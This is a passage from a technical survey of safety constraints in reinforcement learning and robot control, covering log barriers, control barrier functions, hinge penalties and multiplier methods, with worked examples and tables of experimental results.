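Because the barrier acts on the average cost, it keeps the average away from the limit but doesn't make the agent averse to bad individual runs. In the running example the average cost is x, so the agent settles at 1 − μ however noisy the runs are, which is 0.9 when μ = 0.1. If the noise is normal, 16% of runs violate the limit when the standard deviation is 0.1, and 42% do when it is 0.5. A barrier on each outcome would instead give the spread gamble an infinite penalty, because its cost can reach 1.4.

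Liu and colleagues prove that the barrier reduces the agent's reward by at most m/t, where m is the number of limits. Their proof assumes that a point where the objective stops improving is the best one overall, which is true of convex problems but not of neural networks in general. In the running example, the reduction is exactly 1/t, so the bound is tight. A larger t makes the reduction smaller, and in their experiments it led to higher reward and higher cost but slower training.

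If each extra unit of average cost earns r units of reward, the agent stops where μ/slack = r, so its slack, or margin below the limit, is μ/r. The agent goes close to the limit when taking more risk earns a lot of reward. When it earns almost none, the agent stays far away and loses little, so a wide margin alone is not evidence of overcaution.

One of the IPO experiments illustrates this with a simulated game called Point-Gather, in which an agent collects apples while avoiding bombs. Liu and colleagues raised the limit from an average of 0.1 bombs per game to 1, which an untrained agent already met because it hit about 0.8. They compared IPO with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a 2017 method that restricts each update to policies predicted to meet the limit. The CPO agent's average rose to about 1 bomb, while the IPO agent's fell to about 0.25. Both earned almost as much reward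 as agents trained by similar methods with no limit. The barrier penalized bombs even within the limit, so the IPO agent learned to avoid those it did not need to hit.

On the original limits, IPO earned more reward at lower cost than CPO in three simulated tasks. In another test, IPO still met its limit with random noise added to the agent's actions at a setting of 0.5. These comparisons all use average cost, so they don't show how often single games went badly.

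### Staying safe during training

An engineer tuning a real machine needs every setting tested along the way to be safe, not just the final one, because an unsafe setting could break the machine. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) presents a barrier method for this situation. The method uses only noisy measurements of performance and safety, and is designed to keep every tested setting within the limits.

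The method, called LB-SGD, must start from a setting that the engineer already knows to be safe, with some slack on every limit. At each step it averages a batch of measurements to compute the direction that most improves the objective with the barrier included, along with a cautious estimate of the remaining slack. It then chooses a step short enough to use at most half of the slack on any limit. These steps can approach a limit but never cross it, unless noise makes one of the cautious estimates wrong. The designer sets the probability of such an error in advance, for the whole training run.

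The barrier prevents repeated halving of the slack from bringing the system arbitrarily close to the limit. With a single limit, the barrier's push away from it is proportional to μ divided by the slack, while the objective's pull has a fixed maximum. Once the slack falls below some fraction of μ, the push exceeds the pull and the next step moves the system away from the limit. Usmanova and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the slack never falls below a fixed multiple of μ.

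By the formula, that multiple is at most 1/24 with one limit, 1/800 with two and about three billionths with five. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real system may keep much more slack. The proof also assumes that the engineer knows how quickly the slope of each safety measure can change, and that near the boundary some direction always leads away from all the nearby limits at once.

The main drawback of the method's safety is the number of measurements it requires. To compute the barrier's push, the method divides by an estimate of the slack, so when the slack is small, a small error in the estimate becomes a large error in the push. The closer the system gets to a limit, the more measurements the method must average before it can safely move. For general problems, the total number of measurements grows as 1/μ⁷, so halving the weight μ multiplies it by up to 128. Without any safety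 requirement, the number needed by the best possible method grows as 1/ε⁴ in the hardest cases, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies it by 16.

A larger weight μ would speed up training but reduce reward. For convex problems, Usmanova and colleagues show that this reduction is at most roughly proportional to μ. The designer therefore can't have fast training, a wide margin and a nearly optimal result together.

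LB-SGD's safety guarantee covers only the quantity that the engineer constrains, which may be just a robot's average cost per run.

### Agents that start outside the limit

Neural networks usually begin training with random parameters, so the first policy may already violate the limit. The barrier is undefined there, so it can't guide the algorithm back within the limit. Just inside the limit, the barrier's slope becomes so steep that a single update can change the policy far too much.

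A simple fix is to cap the penalty at some large value. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) points out that this makes the penalty flat beyond the cap. The algorithm then receives no signal to reduce a violation and may ignore it.

They instead use a smoothed barrier from earlier work on constrained neural networks. It follows the logarithm until the slack falls to μ², then becomes a straight line with a slope of 1/μ. The two pieces have the same slope where they meet. The line extends past the limit, so the penalty is finite everywhere. With μ = 0.1, the line begins at a slack of 0.01 and has a slope of 10.

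In the running example, the smoothed barrier yields a solution even with normal noise. When it is applied to each outcome with μ = 0.1, the agent settles near 0.80 and violates the limit in about 2.4% of runs. The agent's Arrow-Pratt measure of risk aversion climbs to 100 as the slack falls to 0.01, where the barrier becomes linear, and then drops abruptly to zero. Beyond that point the agent still prefers a smaller violation to a larger one, but it is indifferent between a certain violation of 0.5 and an even chance of 0.1 or 0.9.

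Zhang and colleagues built the smoothed barrier into an algorithm called CSAC-LB. It trains a separate network, the safety critic, to predict the future cost of each action in each situation, and applies the penalty to those predictions. The agent can therefore be averse to differences in predicted cost between situations, but not to random variation around each prediction, because the prediction is already an average.

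They also made a change that removes the barrier's safety margin. A small penalty inside the limit could lead to a less rewarding policy, so they made the penalty zero there and started the logarithmic rise at the limit. With the setting they used in their experiments, the slope is 0.5 just past the limit and rises to 2 once the excess reaches 0.75. Without noise, an agent in the running example would pass the limit and stop at 1.5, where the slope reaches 1. The size of the overshoot depends on the scales of reward and cost, but the penalty's shape gives the agent no reason to keep a margin inside the limit.

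The experiments fit this analysis. In a simulated navigation task, two of the three comparison methods had fewer violations than CSAC-LB, but only because their agents stayed near the starting point. The third, which adjusts the weight of the safety penalty during training, learned to navigate well and then got worse. Violations were rare in this task, so that weight fell close to zero and the agent risked ignoring the limit.

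In a second task, a simulated four-legged robot had to save energy while keeping its speed within 20% of a target. CSAC-LB was the only method to learn this at both target speeds, 0.375 and 0.9 meters per second. The method with the adjustable penalty weight produced a robot that held its starting pose, an extreme case of overcaution. CSAC-LB's policy was also the only one that worked on a real robot, and Zhang and colleagues credit this to the policy spending much of its training near the edge of the permitted region. They trained each method five times in simulation but report no returns or violation rates for the real-robot test.

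### A barrier that recedes

A barrier with a fixed weight always gives the agent a different objective from the one the designer wanted. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) try to remove this bias while keeping the gradual approach to the limit. If a designer slowly lowers a barrier's weight to zero, the best policy follows a route called the central path. In the running example without noise, this is the path x = 1 − μ, which ends at the limit. Milosevic and colleagues argue that a policy that reaches the limit too early may get stuck there with a poor reward.

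The C3PO algorithm imitates the central path without using a logarithm. At each update, it allows the predicted average cost to rise by a fixed share of the remaining slack, 5% in the paper's experiments, and penalizes any further rise in proportion to its size. An agent that used its full allowance at every update would halve its slack about every 14 updates. Control barrier functions apply a similar rule to a robot's individual movements. If the policy is over the limit, C3PO penalizes the whole excess, so training doesn't have to start from a safe policy.

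By this logic, C3PO should end up near the limit with no lasting loss of reward. Milosevic and colleagues tested it on eight simulated robot tasks with an average cost limit of 25, training each algorithm five times for 10 million steps. For each task, the table compares C3PO with whichever of six other constrained algorithms had the highest return while meeting the limit.

| Task | C3PO return | C3PO cost | Best compliant rival's return | That rival's cost |
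|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 | 15.0 | 3,122 | 21.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 | 13.3 | 3,033 | 23.2 |
| Humanoid | 5,389 | 1.2 | 5,877 | 20.3 |
| Hopper | 1,674 | 9.9 | 1,657 | 18.6 |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 | 5.0 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| PointPush | 4.5 | 20.2 | 1.0 | 22.8 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 | 37.9 | 19.3 | 23.3 |
| CarButton | 2.3 | 53.4 | −1.2 | 23.8 |

The clearest sign of overcaution is on Humanoid, where C3PO used about a twentieth of the permitted cost and its return was 8% lower than that of the best compliant rival. Its return was also 19% lower on HalfCheetah and 13% lower on RacecarCircle, although its returns there varied a lot between training runs. On Hopper, staying well below the limit did not reduce its return. C3PO violated the limit on PointGoal and CarButton, and its cost on CarButton was more than double the limit.

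The comparison puts C3PO at a disadvantage, because it is measured against the best of six rivals on each task. Even so, the theory doesn't predict margins this wide at the end of training. The 5% rule restricts how quickly the policy can use up its slack, but doesn't require the policy to use it. The experiments can't show whether C3PO was still approaching the limit when training stopped or had settled on a cautious policy.

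### A smoothed barrier on the average

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the barrier fixed and uses the same smoothed shape as CSAC-LB, but retains the penalty inside the limit. Its method, PCPO, applies the barrier to the policy's predicted average cost. PCPO also gives the agent a bonus near the limit, meant to encourage exploration within the permitted region.

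A preprint of the same paper by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reports results on four simulated walking robots. The limit on each robot's average cost was half that of an agent trained without a limit. The table again shows the best competing algorithm that met the limit, this time out of four, each trained six times.

| Robot | Cost limit | PCPO return | PCPO cost | Best compliant rival's return | That rival's cost |
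|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,342 | 239.5 | 1,120 | 218.7 |
| Walker2D | 333 | 3,573 | 313.3 | 2,786 | 295.8 |
| Ant | 465 | 3,752 | 448.5 | 3,389 | 443.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 3,747 | 431.8 | 2,680 | 429.3 |

PCPO ended 4% to 6% below every limit, so the margin the mathematics predicts did appear. It also had the highest average return on all four robots, even counting methods that broke the limit, so the margin didn't put it at a disadvantage. An agent that stopped exactly at the limit might have earned more, but the experiment didn't include one. The bonus near the limit may also have contributed, so the results aren't evidence for the barrier alone.

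PCPO's average costs were more consistent than those of most competing methods. On HalfCheetah, the 95% confidence interval for its cost was ±16, compared with ±294 for a method that adjusts the weight of a penalty on cost. The interval describes uncertainty about the average across training runs, so it doesn't show whether the costs of PCPO's individual episodes were more predictable.

Yang and colleagues also state a theorem that PCPO always accumulates fewer violations during training than methods with an adjustable penalty weight. The proof compares the minimum improvement that each method guarantees per update. A higher guaranteed minimum doesn't imply fewer actual violations, so only the experiments support the claim.

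## Control barrier functions on robots

Engineers use control barrier functions on walking robots, drones and cars. Unlike a logarithmic barrier, which changes an agent's training objective, a control barrier function filters the robot's commands. At every moment, the robot's ordinary controller proposes a command, such as a speed or a steering angle, and the filter checks whether it would use up slack faster than a permitted rate. If it would, the filter substitutes the nearest command that keeps to the rate. Otherwise, the robot carries out the original command.

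A penalty weighs violations against reward, so a large enough reward can make a violation worthwhile. The filter's calculation doesn't include reward, so increasing the reward can't make it permit a violation. The filter also doesn't average over possible outcomes, so it has no certainty equivalent or Arrow-Pratt measure. It affects risk through how the permitted rate depends on slack.

### The safe set and the permitted rate

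Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the standard theory. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state, which includes its position and often its speed. The safe set contains every state in which h is zero or more. The value of h serves as slack: it is positive within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter enforces the condition

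dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where dh/dt is the rate at which slack changes and α is the permitted-rate function. The designer can choose any α that is zero at zero slack and always increases with slack. Far from the limit, slack may therefore fall quickly. At the limit it may not fall at all, and beyond the limit it must rise. A robot that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition never leaves the set. If noise pushes it out anyway, the same condition drives it back.

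Some earlier methods did not let slack fall anywhere, which would stop a robot from moving closer to an obstacle. The first control barrier functions used a quantity that grows to infinity at the limit, as a logarithmic barrier does. Ames and colleagues generally prefer the newer form because it still works outside the safe set.

### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot moves along a line toward a wall. Its position is x, its speed is u, and the limit is at x = 1 meter. Slack is 1 − x, which falls at the rate u. With the linear function α(h) = γh, the filter's condition becomes

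u ≤ γ(1 − x).

If the controller always commands a higher speed than this, the robot moves at exactly the permitted speed. Slack then follows h(t) = h(0)·e^(−γt), so it halves every 0.69/γ seconds and never reaches zero. C3PO limits its training updates in the same way.

The table describes a robot that starts 1 meter from the limit with a controller that always commands 1 meter per second. The filter starts to slow the robot when the slack falls to 1/γ, and the robot brakes hardest at that moment.

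| γ, per second | Slack when braking starts | Hardest braking | Time to come within 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | 1 m/s² | 4.6 s |
| 2 | 0.50 m | 2 m/s² | 2.5 s |
| 5 | 0.20 m | 5 m/s² | 1.4 s |
| 10 | 0.10 m | 10 m/s² | 1.1 s |

A small γ makes the robot overcautious, slowing it long before it needs to slow down. A large γ lets it arrive almost as fast as it would without a filter, but requires braking that few robots can deliver. In *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* (2025), a higher γ also made the filter less conservative in an experiment on a real robot arm, and the arm still stayed out of the forbidden areas. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) points out that a large γ also makes the filter more sensitive once it starts to act. In the wall example, a 1 cm error in the measured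 position changes the permitted speed by 1 cm per second if γ is 1, and by 10 cm per second if γ is 10.

The shape of α matters as well as its steepness. With the cubic function α(h) = h³, a robot with 0.5 m of slack may approach at 0.125 m/s, a quarter of the speed that the linear function allows with γ = 1. With 0.1 m of slack, it may approach at 1 mm/s and would need 83 minutes to come within 1 cm of the limit.

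### Settling beside the limit

If the robot's target is at x = 2, beyond the limit, the controller keeps commanding it forward, and the slack shrinks toward zero for any γ. The value of γ affects how fast the robot approaches the limit but not where it ends up. If the target is at x = 0.99, the filter lets the robot reach it and stop 1 cm from the limit. Boundary-hugging is therefore the normal result whenever the task pulls a robot toward the limit. A logarithmic barrier with weight μ, by contrast, stops the agent of the running example at 1 − μ.

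In two or three dimensions, a robot can also get stuck at the edge of the unsafe region. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) show in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that combining the filter with a rule for driving the robot to its target can create new resting points there. Some of these points are stable, so a robot that stops at one returns to it after a small nudge and never reaches its target, although it stays within the safety limit. This can happen even with a linear system and a single convex obstacle.

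Reis and colleagues propose an extended controller that avoids these resting points on the boundary. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) offers another modification, which removes all unwanted resting points inside the safe set. On the boundary, it removes only those where the robot's command has no immediate effect on slack.

### How far a disturbance can push the robot

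Suppose that wind or a slope pushes the robot toward the wall at up to w meters per second, and the filter doesn't account for it. The robot's actual speed is then its commanded speed plus the push, so the filter guarantees only that

dh/dt ≥ −γh − w.

The slack h can fall only while γh + w is positive, so it cannot drop below −w/γ, and the worst violation is w/γ. For a push w of 0.1 m/s, that is 10 cm if γ is 1 and 1 cm if γ is 10. A larger γ reduces the worst violation because, once the robot is past the limit, the filter commands a retreat speed of γ times the excess distance. If the push is constant and the target lies beyond the limit, the robot comes to rest at this worst point.

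This bound is a special case of a result in *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (Alan, Molnar and colleagues, 2023). For other permitted-rate functions, the worst violation is the distance past the limit at which α requires the robot to retreat as fast as it is being pushed. With the cubic function and a push of 0.1 m/s, that distance is 46 cm, more than four times the violation under the linear function with γ = 1. The cubic function makes the robot approach the limit far more gently, but it requires almost no retreat when the violation is small.

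The bound also holds only if pushes have a maximum size. Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so a designer must instead limit how often violations occur or use a measure of the worst outcomes, as CVaR barrier functions do.

A simulation in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shows that raising γ may not reduce the number of violations. The filter used a simplified model of a humanoid robot, and the robot's motion differed from the model. At every γ from 1 to 50, about half of the collisions in the planned hand movement still happened. The formula may explain this, because a larger γ makes violations shallower but doesn't prevent them, and the experiment counted every violation, however small. A version of the filter with a margin for disturbances did better.

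### Adding a margin

A designer who expects a push can subtract an allowance m from the permitted speed:

u ≤ γ(1 − x) − m.

With an allowance of m and a largest push of w, slack can now fall no lower than (m − w)/γ. The robot can therefore violate the limit by up to (w − m)/γ if m is smaller than w, and it stays short of the limit even under the worst push if m is larger. With no push, it stops m/γ short of the limit, which is 10 cm for an allowance of 0.1 m/s and γ = 1. In this design, γ does affect where the robot ends up, and a smaller γ widens the margin.

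Alan, Molnar and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated pendulum pushed by a force of up to 2 newtons. The pendulum left the safe set when the filter was designed for half the true disturbance, and stayed within a smaller region than safety required when the filter was designed for double. Their method can also give a stronger guarantee than input-to-state safety, an earlier theory that bounds the violation a disturbance causes. In the wall example with γ = 1 and a push of 0.1 m/s, an allowance of the same size prevents any violation, but the earlier theory could rule out only violations deeper than 2.5 cm.

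Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, tried such a margin on a full-size automated truck. The truck had to keep a safe distance from a vehicle ahead that might brake hard. The filter kept this distance in simulation, but the real brakes behaved differently from the model, and the truck got too close. The researchers measured the difference and added a margin to match. The truck then braked early and hard enough to stay safe, and they report no loss of performance. They also made the margin smaller when the truck had more distance to spare, so that it interfered less.

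### Margins that shrink as the model improves

A margin for the worst case wastes performance if the robot's model turns out to be accurate. Gutierrez and Hoagg (2024), in *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vanishing Conservativeness Under Persistency of Excitation*, estimate unknown quantities such as friction while the robot moves, by comparing its recorded motion with the model. Their method also computes an upper bound on the remaining error and makes the margin proportional to that bound. The bound never increases, and the margin shrinks to zero if the robot's motion is varied enough to identify every unknown quantity.

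In one simulation, a pendulum had to follow a swing that reached 99% of its 45-degree limit. With the margin fixed at its initial size, the pendulum stayed safe but couldn't follow the ends of the swing. It followed the whole swing with the adaptive margin and an updated controller. In another simulation, a wheeled robot drove past two obstacles to a goal. It reached the goal only when both the margin and the controller used the improved estimates. Otherwise, it stopped away from the goal.

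These results assume that the model has the right form and that only some of its parameters are unknown. If the model leaves out wind, a robot that has learned its friction perfectly would have no margin left for a gust.

### Hidden assumptions

The robot in the wall example can change its speed instantly, but a real robot has mass and its motors and brakes have limits. Kim (2026) argues in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that many claims about control barrier functions ignore this difference. The safety theorem assumes that some permitted command always exists. Researchers who don't check this assumption have shown only that a robot is safe if a command that keeps it safe always exists.

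A robot moving at speed v with maximum braking a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 5 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², that is 2.5 m. A robot 1 m from a wall at that speed is still within the limit, but no command can prevent a collision. Massiani and colleagues call this a doomed situation. The filter's condition then has no solution, and the guarantee no longer holds. To restore it, the designer must shrink the safe set to states from which the robot can still stop, or restrict the robot's speed.

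Kim simulated robots among 10 randomly placed obstacles in a 10-meter square, with 100 trials for each setting. Robots that could stop instantly never collided, whether they used a barrier filter or a simple rule against entering an obstacle in the next step, so success on such robots is weak evidence that a filter works. When robots had inertia and a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s², those using the simple rule collided in 87% to 93% of trials. The barrier filter's performance depended on its gain, the equivalent of γ. The filter applied the permitted-rate condition twice, with the same gain each time, because commands to these robots changed their speed rather than their position. The table shows the percentage of trials with a collision.

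| Gain | Top speed 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 31% | 33% | 32% | 30% |
| 4 | 17% | 68% | 68% | 63% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 80% | 82% | 77% | 74% |

At higher gains, the filter also found no permitted command in up to 8% of trials. Kim notes that the absence of collisions at gains of 1 and 2 doesn't prove those gains are safe, because another arrangement of obstacles could still cause one.

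Kim also compared the filter with a penalty for breaking the same barrier condition. Kim trained one robot to cross a moving crowd with an ordinary reward and another with the penalty added, then tested both with and without the filter, in 500 runs each. With 20 moving obstacles and no filter, the ordinary robot collided in 19.4% of runs and the penalized robot in 15.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The filter lowered the ordinary robot's rate to 10.8% and the penalized robot's to 9.8%. The filter helped more than the penalty, but collisions remained, and Kim suggests this is because the conditions for several obstacles sometimes conflicted and the robot updated its command only every 0.1 seconds.

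### Changing the permitted rate during a trip

A fixed γ may make the filter too cautious in one situation and its condition impossible to satisfy in another. Parwana and Panagou (2023), in *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, adjust γ as the robot moves. In one of their simulations, a car traveling at 20 m/s approaches a slower car that is braking. It must stay at least 10 m behind and can't brake harder than 0.4 times the acceleration of gravity. With fixed gains, the filter reached a point before the end of the 50-second simulation where no command was permitted. With adjustable gains, the filter relaxed its condition as the brakes approached their maximum, and it had a permitted command throughout. The car still settled at the minimum distance, so the method didn't prevent boundary-hugging. Relaxing the condition helps only while the car still has room to stop.

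In a simulation with several robots, Parwana and Panagou raised the gain for neighbors that were easy to avoid and lowered it for those closing in quickly. With every gain fixed at 0.8, the filter eventually found no permitted command. With a fixed gain of 2 for cooperative robots and 0.8 for the rest, the robots steered so far around one another that they failed to reach their goals. Adjusting the gains let them pass closer together without violating the limit. The method assumed that each robot had exact data on the others' positions and motion.

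A designer can also reduce overcaution by changing how the filter measures slack. One popular barrier for moving obstacles, the collision cone, forbids any velocity aimed into an obstacle, however slow or distant the approach. *SC3BF* (Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu, 2026) adds an allowance for approaching, which is zero at contact and grows with the distance and the robot's speed. In its simplest form, the allowance is 0.18·d·v², where v is the robot's speed and d is the distance along a line that just touches the obstacle's safety circle. At 2 m/s, the robot may approach at 0.72 m/s when d is 1 m, and at 1.44 m/s when d is 2 m.

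They simulated a car-like robot crossing a field of moving obstacles, with 100 random arrangements for each number of obstacles. They tuned γ separately for each method, so the experiment compares the barriers rather than the permitted rates. The last column gives the filter's average change to the robot's commands in successful runs, relative to the maximum acceleration and steering.

| Barrier | Reached goal, 20 obstacles | 50 obstacles | 100 obstacles | Change to commands, 20 obstacles |
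|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision cone | 22% | 6% | 0% | 0.470 |
| Cone with a choice of side | 53% | 38% | 12% | 0.119 |
| Parabola instead of cone | 84% | 48% | 17% | 0.357 |
| Cone with distance allowance | 92% | 67% | 27% | 0.053 |

The version with the allowance interfered least and succeeded most often, so many of the original cone's restrictions were unnecessary. That version still failed in 73% of runs with 100 obstacles. Failures include collisions, runs that took too long and runs in which the filter found no solution, so the figure doesn't show how often the robot hit something. Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu prove that their filter always has a permitted command for one obstacle moving at constant velocity, but a command that avoids one obstacle may steer the robot into another.

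## Hinge penalties and adjustable multipliers in constrained reinforcement learning

A hinge penalty charges nothing while the cost stays within the limit and a fixed price λ for each unit beyond it:

φ(c) = λ · max(0, c − d).

A logarithmic barrier penalizes the agent well before it reaches the limit, but a hinge penalty starts only at the limit. The designer also has to choose the penalty's weight. Many algorithms remove that choice by using a multiplier, a weight that changes during training until the average cost meets the limit.

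### Exact penalties

Suppose the designer applies the hinge to the average cost. In the running example, if the hinge's slope is above 1, each step past the limit adds more penalty than reward, so the agent stops at x = 1. If the slope is below 1, the agent keeps increasing x indefinitely. If the slope is exactly 1, all values of x from 1 upward score the same.

The same reasoning works for any convex problem. Let λ* be the extra reward, per unit of relaxation, that the best policy could earn if the designer relaxed the limit slightly. A policy that exceeds the limit by e can earn at most λ*·e more than the best permitted policy, but it loses λ·e to the penalty. If λ is greater than λ*, any policy that exceeds the limit therefore scores lower than the best permitted policy. The penalty is zero within the limit, so the agent's best policy also solves the original constrained problem. Mathematicians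 call such a penalty exact.

*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) states this theorem for any penalty coefficient at or above λ*. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) requires a coefficient strictly above λ*, and the running example shows why.

An exact penalty usually leads the agent to operate close to the constraint boundary. If taking more risk earns more reward, the constrained optimum has no slack, because the agent could trade any slack for reward. Belouadah and colleagues report a typical case in which a hinge penalty with a weight of 20 left a simulated hopping robot's average cost at 24.4, against a limit of 25.

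When the hinge applies to the average, a penalty weight that is too high does no harm in theory, but the training algorithm works from noisy estimates, and a high weight magnifies their errors. Zhang and colleagues tested several weights on simulated cars, applying the hinge to the predicted future cost in each situation. When the weight was too low, the cost sometimes failed to settle. Once the weight was high enough, raising it further made almost no difference.

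They also compared a hinge penalty with a weight of 5 to an adjustable multiplier, training each five times. In one task, a car earned reward for driving along an avenue, and every time step above 1.5 m/s counted as unsafe. The hinge averaged 5.4 unsafe steps per episode and a reward of 685. The multiplier averaged 7.3 unsafe steps and a reward of 566, and its results varied far more between training runs. In a traffic simulator, the two methods reached the destination about equally often (73% and 74%), but the hinge averaged 4.3 unsafe steps and the multiplier 9.2.

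### The squared hinge

The hinge's abrupt bend makes optimization harder, so some designers square the excess. The penalty becomes w · max(0, c − d)², with weight w. Its slope is zero at the limit and grows beyond it, so an agent that gains reward by crossing the limit will always cross it a little.

In the running example, the slope of the squared hinge on the average cost is 2w(x − 1). This slope reaches 1 at x = 1 + 1/(2w), so the agent stops above 1 for any finite weight, at 1.05 if w is 10 and at 1.005 if w is 100.

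*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) finds the same relationship in a more general setting, where an agent must explore as widely as possible within a constraint. To guarantee a violation of at most ε, the method needs a penalty weight proportional to 1/ε. The number of practice runs in the guarantee grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the permitted violation multiplies the number of runs by about 64. In experiments on a small grid world, however, raising the weight from 1 to 100 only doubled the training time, from about 5,000 to 10,000 epochs, and hardly changed how widely the agent explored.

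### How the price sets the violation rate

The hinge behaves differently if the designer applies it to each outcome. The marginal penalty is then λ in runs that violate the limit and zero in all others, so its average is λ times the probability of a violation. The agent stops where this equals the marginal reward of 1:

P(violation) = 1/λ.

With a multiplier of 20, the agent therefore violates the limit in 5% of runs. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent stops 1.64 standard deviations short of the limit, at x ≈ 0.84.

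| Price λ | Level x | Chance of violating the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | rises without end | – |
| 1.25 | 1.08 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.84 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.1% |

If the designer would accept violations in 5% of runs, a multiplier of 2 makes the agent violate the limit ten times as often as that. A multiplier of 1,000 makes it so cautious that it gives up about a sixth of the reward it could have earned. The right multiplier also depends on the reward. If each unit of x earns r, the violation rate is r/λ, where λ is the multiplier, so an agent with a multiplier of 20 would violate the limit in half its runs if each unit of speed earned 10.

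A per-outcome hinge makes the agent adjust to noise automatically. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.2, the agent drops to 0.67 and still violates the limit in 5% of runs. But its choice of level depends only on how often violations happen. If the same 5% of runs overshot the limit by ten times as much, the agent would stay at the same level, because slowing down slightly would reduce each violation by the same small amount as before. It would give up ten times as much reward to eliminate those overshoots altogether, so it does account for their size, but it can act on that preference only if some available action removes them.

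A squared hinge on each outcome responds to the size of violations. The agent settles at the x where the average excess, counting runs without a violation as zero, equals 1/(2w). With w = 100, x ≈ 0.87 and violations occur in about 10% of runs. Larger overshoots would make the agent slow down further.

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, use a squared hinge of this kind to control a simulated bioreactor. They apply the penalty to a stricter limit than the real one, and use simulations to find how much stricter it must be to make violations of the real limit rare enough. In the running example with w = 100, moving the penalty's limit from 1 to 0.96 would lower the violation rate from about 10% to 5%.

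### The multiplier method

The multiplier method starts with a low price and corrects it during training. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy, and the algorithm records the rewards and costs.
2. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the average reward minus λ times the average cost.
3. It compares the average cost it recorded with the limit d.
4. It changes the price to max(0, λ + η · (average cost − d)), where η is a small step size. The price therefore rises after a violation and falls when there is slack.

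If the multiplier settles above zero, the average cost must equal the limit, since otherwise step 4 would keep changing the multiplier. In the running example, x is then 1 and half of all runs violate the limit. Half of runs also violate it in any other task where costs are distributed symmetrically around their average. If costs are skewed, fewer runs may violate the limit, but those that do can exceed it by much more. For example, an average cost of 25 could come from ten runs with a cost of 25 each, or from nine with a cost of zero and one with a cost of 250.

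Like any linear penalty, the multiplier does not make the agent averse to spread in its costs. A designer who wants fewer violations can lower d, but choosing the new value requires knowing how noisy the costs are.

### Why the price oscillates

The algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ in response to past violations, so λ is usually out of date. Suppose that in each round of the running example, the agent adds 0.01 × (1 − λ) to its level x, and the algorithm adds 0.01 × (x − 1) to λ. The correct value of λ is 1. Training begins with x at the limit of 1 and λ at 0.5.

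| Round | Level x | Price λ | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | The price is too low, so the level rises past the limit |
| 157 | 1.5 | 1.0 | The price is right, but the violation keeps pushing it up |
| 314 | 1.0 | 1.5 | The agent meets the limit, but the high price keeps pushing the level down |
| 471 | 0.5 | 1.0 | The price is right again, but the slack keeps pushing it down |

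The agent alternates between violating the limit and being overcautious. This cycle repeats about every 628 rounds and never dies out. In most real tasks, each extra unit of risk brings less reward than the last, which makes the swings shrink over time.

The average level over a full cycle is 1, so the training run meets the limit on average even though half of its policies violate it. Wolf and colleagues criticize earlier guarantees for multiplier methods for covering only averages over training, which lets violations cancel against slack. A designer has to deploy a single policy, which may be one that violates the limit.

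The experiments compare a squared hinge with a multiplier method late in training. In the last 1,000 epochs of ten training runs on the grid world, the agent met the constraint, or missed it by at most 0.01, at 92% of checkpoints with the squared hinge and 51% with the multiplier. When the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart without leaving a stretch of track, the figures were 94% and 53%. The multiplier's results are close to the 50% that a steady oscillation around the limit would produce.

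A common way to reduce the oscillation is to penalize the current excess as well as the accumulated excess. In the running example, this extra penalty slows the agent as soon as it passes the limit, before the multiplier has risen enough to do so, and each swing becomes smaller than the last. CPPO-PID, a 2020 method, adds such a penalty and another that depends on how fast the excess is growing. Augmented Lagrangian methods get a similar effect by using a squared penalty alongside the multiplier.

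### Multipliers on Safety Gym

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, became a standard test for these methods. Its simulated robots, Point, Car and Doggo, must reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards. Zhang and colleagues note that Safety Gym came with reference versions of multiplier methods and of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). According to Belouadah and colleagues, early studies found that simpler methods could match or beat methods like CPO, which need much more computation.

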